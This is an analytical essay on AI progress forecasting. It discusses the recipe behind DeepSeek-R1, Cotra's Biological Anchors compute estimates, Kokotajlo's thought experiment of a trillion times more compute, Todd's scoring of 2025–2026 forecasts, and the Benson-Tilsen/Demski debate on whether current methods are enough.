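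An ability that shows up once in a thousand tries was already there before training if a good verifier can pick out the successes, though using it takes a thousand times as much computing. Training the model to succeed every time removes that extra computing, which may be enough to turn a curiosity into a product. Without a verifier, the ability was useless before training, so training created something of value. The claim that an ability was already there means little if the number of tries is unlimited, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, and in that sense every base model can already prove every theorem.

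### How rewarding final answers came to work

The training recipe behind today's reasoning models is simple, so its late arrival needs explaining. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better at arithmetic and logic when the prompt told them to work step by step. Over the next two years people tried cleverer prompts, had models criticise their own answers, and paid experts to grade individual steps of reasoning. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1.

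The purest version, R1-Zero, started from a large base model and used problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning. Training then made attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In a group of 16 with four right answers, for example, the average reward for correctness is 0.25, so training weights each right attempt three times as heavily as each wrong one. The model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and it learned to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes.

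People had tried rewarding only final answers before. The robotics researcher Eric Jang, who says he is guessing from outside the labs, thinks this failed mainly because the base models were too weak and almost never wrote a coherent line of reasoning that training could reinforce. He thinks success also required training the model on its own latest attempts, checking answers with a program instead of a learned judge, and having enough hardware to generate very many long attempts. He adds that the approach took some courage, since the prevailing view was that a model would not learn to reason unless someone graded the steps.

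The arithmetic of repeated sampling supports the main part of his interpretation. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none beats the group's average on correctness, and the model learns nothing from them about solving it. A model with a 15.6 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt succeeds at least once in 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts, compared with 1.6 percent of groups if its chance is 0.1 percent.

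DeepSeek's account also supports him. In the longer version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the team wrote that it first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. These models did not improve meaningfully on the AIME problems, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved with the same kind of training.

His claim that the earlier attempts produced illogical gibberish is less well supported. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers on school mathematics as grading each step, though the reasoning contained more mistakes. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to tidy it up.

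*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, is a cleaner test of how much the starting model matters. It compares two models of the same size, Qwen and Llama, after identical reinforcement learning on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30. Before the training, Qwen already had a habit of checking its work and backing up when stuck, and Llama mostly did not. When the researchers first showed Llama worked examples with those habits, it caught up without more weights or a new algorithm. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well.

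This case shows that a practical training recipe can sometimes be missing only because the base model is too weak. Building a stronger one took years of work on data, network design and hardware, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model's training data probably included many answers written by OpenAI's models. In 2023, nobody could have told from the failures alone which abandoned methods would work on a stronger model.

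ARC Prize drew the opposite lesson at the time, writing in its post on o3 that the result proved "architecture is everything" and that further progress depended on new ideas. A month later, DeepSeek got similar behaviour by taking a transformer trained to predict text and rewarding it for right answers. A researcher in 2022 would have recognised nearly all of DeepSeek's published recipe. OpenAI has not published o3's recipe, which may contain something more.

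DeepSeek's paper also lists methods that failed, including grading individual steps and an AlphaZero-style tree search over pieces of text. Jang expects that grading steps could come back into use now that base models reason better, and nobody can rule out the same for tree search.

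## Forecasts that depend on whether a path is known

A forecaster can estimate when AI will have an ability without knowing the training recipe for it. If present methods would produce the ability in an enormous training run, the cost of that run is an upper bound on the cost of getting the ability, because people will use a better method only if it is cheaper. People have measured how fast computing gets cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve, so the forecaster can estimate when somebody will be able to afford the run. The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 2020, long enough ago to check how well the approach works.

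### The price of repeating evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report, known as Biological Anchors, estimating when companies would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. There was no recipe for transformative AI from which she could calculate the compute needed, so she took several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain, and combined them into a range. According to Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the middle of her range was roughly 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

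She estimated that running evolution again would take about 10^41 FLOP. A machine that does 10^18 operations a second would need about 3 × 10^15 years. Repeating evolution is a brute-force way to produce intelligence, by generating creatures and keeping the ones that survive until intelligence appears. We know this worked once on Earth, but that is a weaker guarantee than exhaustive search offers, because anyone asking whether evolution can produce intelligence must live on a planet where it did. Forecasters can still use the compute estimate.

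Turning the number into a date requires growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives rates for 2020 to 2025 from the research group Epoch. The computing available for a training run grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each FLOP about three times as useful every year, so effective computing grew almost 11-fold a year. If those rates held, GPT-3's 10^23 FLOPs would grow to the equivalent of 10^35 in about 2032 and 10^41 in 2037 or 2038. An error of a factor of a million in the estimate of the computing needed would therefore move the date by less than six years, so such crude guesses can still be useful.

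Cotra's own forecast centred on the 2050s, about twenty years too late according to the retrospective. Her figures for spending and chip prices were close, and she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by 200 percent a year. Over ten years, the first rate makes each FLOP 14 times as effective, and the second makes it 59,000 times as effective.

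Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 image classifier needed 44 times less training than a 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of roughly 70 percent a year. She chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can't tune their methods on a model that doesn't exist yet, and partly because such a model might need progress on several separate problems. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Later research found that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one.

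Cotra also allowed for breakthroughs that would make it feasible to train such a model when it had been impossible before. Growth rates can't predict when those breakthroughs will happen. Her method gives a date only if today's approach could produce such a model given enough compute, and other forecasters disagreed most about whether it could.

### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo, a philosopher studying AI forecasts, reversed Cotra's question by asking what people could build with a fixed amount of computing. He imagined that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory to match, while researchers had only the ideas they actually had by 2020. A project that took 10^23 FLOP in our world could then use 10^35. He described five such projects.

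OmegaStar would be a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, enlarged by a factor of ten million to about the size of a human brain. It would train on all 30,000 games in the online shop Steam and on predicting text, images and video. Amp(GPT-7) would start from a language model with 10^17 weights, trained on the world's text, audio and video. People would write a library of prompts that made the model split up tasks, search the web or check its own answers, and would organise many calls to the model into what Kokotajlo called a bureaucracy. The computer would then run 50,000 bureaucracies, breed new ones from the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

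Crystal Nights would repeat evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimates that this would take a million times more computing than these imaginary machines could supply, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the food that big brains require, and rewarding cleverness directly, as dog breeders select for the traits they want. Skunkworks would design machines by trial and error, such as by testing a thousand variants of a rocket engine over a thousand generations in very detailed simulations. Neuromorph would simulate a human brain from an imperfect scan. Simulating one year would take about 10^25 FLOP, so there would be enough computing for ten billion attempts to get the details right.

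Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI within the five years at 90 percent, while Cotra's range implied about 50 percent. He thought someone who answered 80 percent should expect transformative AI in about 2040 instead of 2050. He also recognized that saying more computing would be enough means little, since theorems already guarantee that a large enough network can represent almost any function. Naming a fixed amount of computing made the claim falsifiable.

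A reviewer objected that the five descriptions list each project's inputs but not its outputs. GPT-3's real budget would have covered a small version of Amp with about 1,600 generations, and nobody could say why 1,600 would be too few or 50,000 enough. Kokotajlo answered that he had left readers to draw their own conclusions, and that he could have made much the same point with a million times more computing, though not with a thousand times more.

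Later evidence supports the reviewer's objection. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the abilities that appeared as OpenAI's models got better at predicting text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. Later models added fluent conversation, then useful step-by-step reasoning, and recently breakthroughs in mathematics and computer security. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects further abilities at the next levels but doesn't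 know what they will be.

### What the new abilities cost

Nobody has 10^35 FLOP available, so Kokotajlo's experiment remains imaginary. Amp is the one of his five projects that most resembles the leading systems of 2026, which developers build by starting with a model that predicts text and adding further training, tools and teams of agents. No leading developer built its system by repeating evolution or copying a brain.

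These systems also took far less compute to train than the forecasts allowed for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. 10^26 FLOP is one-billionth of Cotra's middle estimate.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Cotra and Kokotajlo were counting FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since then, one FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 730 in 2020, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28. This is still less than a millionth of 10^35.

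This is consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which was only that 10^35 would probably be enough. Cotra's question is also still open, because AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a year when training runs were this small, and a forecaster who expected that to take computing on the scale of evolution would have overestimated the amount needed by many orders of magnitude.

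Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some of his evidence compares models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, with their scores on an index of general ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
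|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below two of them. The reasoning models score higher because of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

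Kaplan can see figures that outsiders can't, but his word "most" still allows for a few larger models. Reinforcement learning also uses computing, so the table doesn't separate ideas from hardware. The cost of a training run excludes the experiments behind its design, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need a great deal of computing to find better algorithms, a forecast that treats computing and algorithms as separate inputs will be misleading. Better prediction also mattered again in 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and Pachocki says the groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

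### How the forecasters scored

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (Todd 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers' forecasts were closer but still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

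| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
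| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

The largest error is in the last row, where the researchers, answering in December 2024, were wrong by 28 years. Todd did little better, giving a 7 percent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. In other words, he thought developers had a path to the first ability but not to the second, and the same path led to both.

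Todd's scores come from a single period of unusually fast progress, which makes any cautious forecaster look bad. Even so, he and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly fast.

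### Steel, bridges and unlimited retries

Cotra and Kokotajlo both assumed that known methods would probably work with enough resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued about that assumption in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), where they discussed whether, by about 2030, developers would build AI that outdoes people at almost everything.

Benson-Tilsen holds that a powerful mind depends on several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through a vast search with rich feedback, and people have found few of them so far. He says we shouldn't assume that a program happens to contain the missing ideas, just as we wouldn't assume that a heap of steel happens to be a bridge. He calls it silly to argue that a very large network must contain a suitable circuit somewhere among all its possible circuits, because training finds only the circuits that its method and data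 lead to, not the best of all circuits of a given size. His point is that a circuit can be representable without being learnable, and the small networks that failed to learn graph search support this.

He also doubts that the training data contain the ideas. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the false starts, discarded combinations and small hunches that led to them, so training on their papers exposes a model to little of the process of discovery.

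Demski agreed that the right circuits must be within reach of training and that the data must favour them, and he expected both conditions to hold. Mateusz, who had attended an earlier debate between the two, compared the discussion to whack-a-mole, since whenever Demski finds a remedy for one shortfall, another will pop up. Demski gave a more general argument in reply. He said this is a serious problem for AI safety, where the first mistake might kill everyone, but not for building capabilities, where developers can fail and try again without limit. He added that developers don't need to fix everything, only enough for AI to speed up their own research.

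In a comment, Mateusz replied that unlimited retries lead to success given unlimited time, but the claim was about 2030. The argument from retries has the same weakness as the case for exhaustive search, which also succeeds eventually.

In Demski's favor, though, developers learn something from each failure, so their search isn't blind. By his rough count, the labs had made two major changes to how they train language models in about four years, first adding human feedback and then rewarding answers that a program can check. At that rate, he thought, people would find only one or two more before AI became a real help with the research.

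Demski began with a probability of 50 to 60 percent and ended at about 30 percent. Benson-Tilsen gave the labs' current research less than a 4 percent chance of producing general AI by 2030, and in the comments he put his own estimate at 0.5 to 1 percent. Demski also wrote that if nothing changed except the size of training runs, which he expected to grow 568-fold in five years, he would give no more than 10 percent. Both men thought the 2025 recipe was unlikely to be enough with more computing alone, but they disagreed about how hard the remaining ideas would be to find.

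### The shortfalls since 2025

Both men named things that the models of 2025 couldn't do. Demski said that when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one that looked plausible but assumed its conclusion, and that in newer models' proofs the error was only harder to spot. Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that developers have overcome this. Demski also found that models could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when applying it in a slightly unfamiliar way. After AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, it is hard to believe that models still generally can't use mathematics in new ways.

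Cole Wyeth, a commenter, thought the models' main weakness was getting things done. Claude had failed to run a vending-machine business sensibly and couldn't finish the children's game Pokémon. Wyeth said he would change his mind if AI could handle realistic software tasks that take a person more than 8 to 16 hours. By November 2026 the best public models were completing about half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Most of the gap Wyeth described has closed, although those tasks have checkable answers and the work he had in mind often doesn't.

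Models still need far more data than people do. Demski had hoped this would change, because in the BabyLM contest, networks trained on about as much text as a person encounters had reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that this meant the networks did much worse than current models. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many.

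It is less clear whether AI can now invent ideas of its own. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years, language models wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or do insightful science by themselves. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the spirit of this prediction. But his prediction was about concepts rather than theorems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis began with a mathematician's ideas.

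Demski's hope that AI would speed up the research has partly come true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities there improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to the same study. Benson-Tilsen had doubted that AI would more than double the speed of the research that matters, and the estimate is about at that limit. He also thought the labs were mostly working on the wrong things, in which case doing them faster wouldn't help much.

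Outsiders can't examine the finding closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

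People still disagree about whether present methods are enough. Pachocki leans towards thinking they are. He describes modern AI as mostly the product of one simple process, training a very large predictor, and notes the remarkable range of abilities it has produced. But he isn't relying on today's version of that process, because he expects that many fundamental improvements to it could arrive as soon as 2027.

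*The sample efficiency black hole* is more sceptical. It argues that models have improved mainly because developers trained them on more and better data, with hundreds of experts writing examples for each skill, and that reinforcement learning works only when a model already has some chance of finding the right answer. If so, present methods can produce almost any skill if somebody pays for the examples, but there is little reason to expect them to produce a system that learns a new trade as quickly as a person does. Mathematics is a poor test of this argument, because proof checkers let a model practise on as many problems as developers can supply.

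### Three different claims

People in these disputes often confuse three claims: that nobody knows a path to some ability, that no path exists, and that nobody will find one soon.

The first claim is about the present, and outsiders can usually check it by asking experts. It can still be wrong when a company keeps its methods secret. OpenAI, for example, had a working recipe for reasoning models months before anyone published one.

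The claim that no path exists needs a proof, like the recent one that rules out any short formula for the permanent. Many failed attempts don't prove it, as the sudden progress on 3SUM showed. The claim is also implausible from the start for any ability that people already have, since evolution found a path of some kind. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation needed to follow that path again.

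Forecasting that nobody will find a path soon requires some estimate of how quickly ideas arrive. Benson-Tilsen reasons that without good evidence that the main ideas are in hand, we should spread our expectations over a long period. That is sensible, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 1 percent. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. AI research had gone 70 years without reaching its goal by 2025, counting from the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, so the rule gives about a 7 percent chance of success in the next five years. Benson-Tilsen needs evidence that the missing ideas are unusually hard to find to justify a much lower figure, and Demski needs evidence that they are unusually close to justify 30 percent. A list of plausible remedies isn't enough, because nobody has shown that they would work or how long they would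 take.

Forecasts have erred in both directions. When no path to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was known, forecasters expected a proof about nine years too late. Simon and Newell had Shannon's design for a chess program to build on, and they expected a computer world champion 29 years too early.
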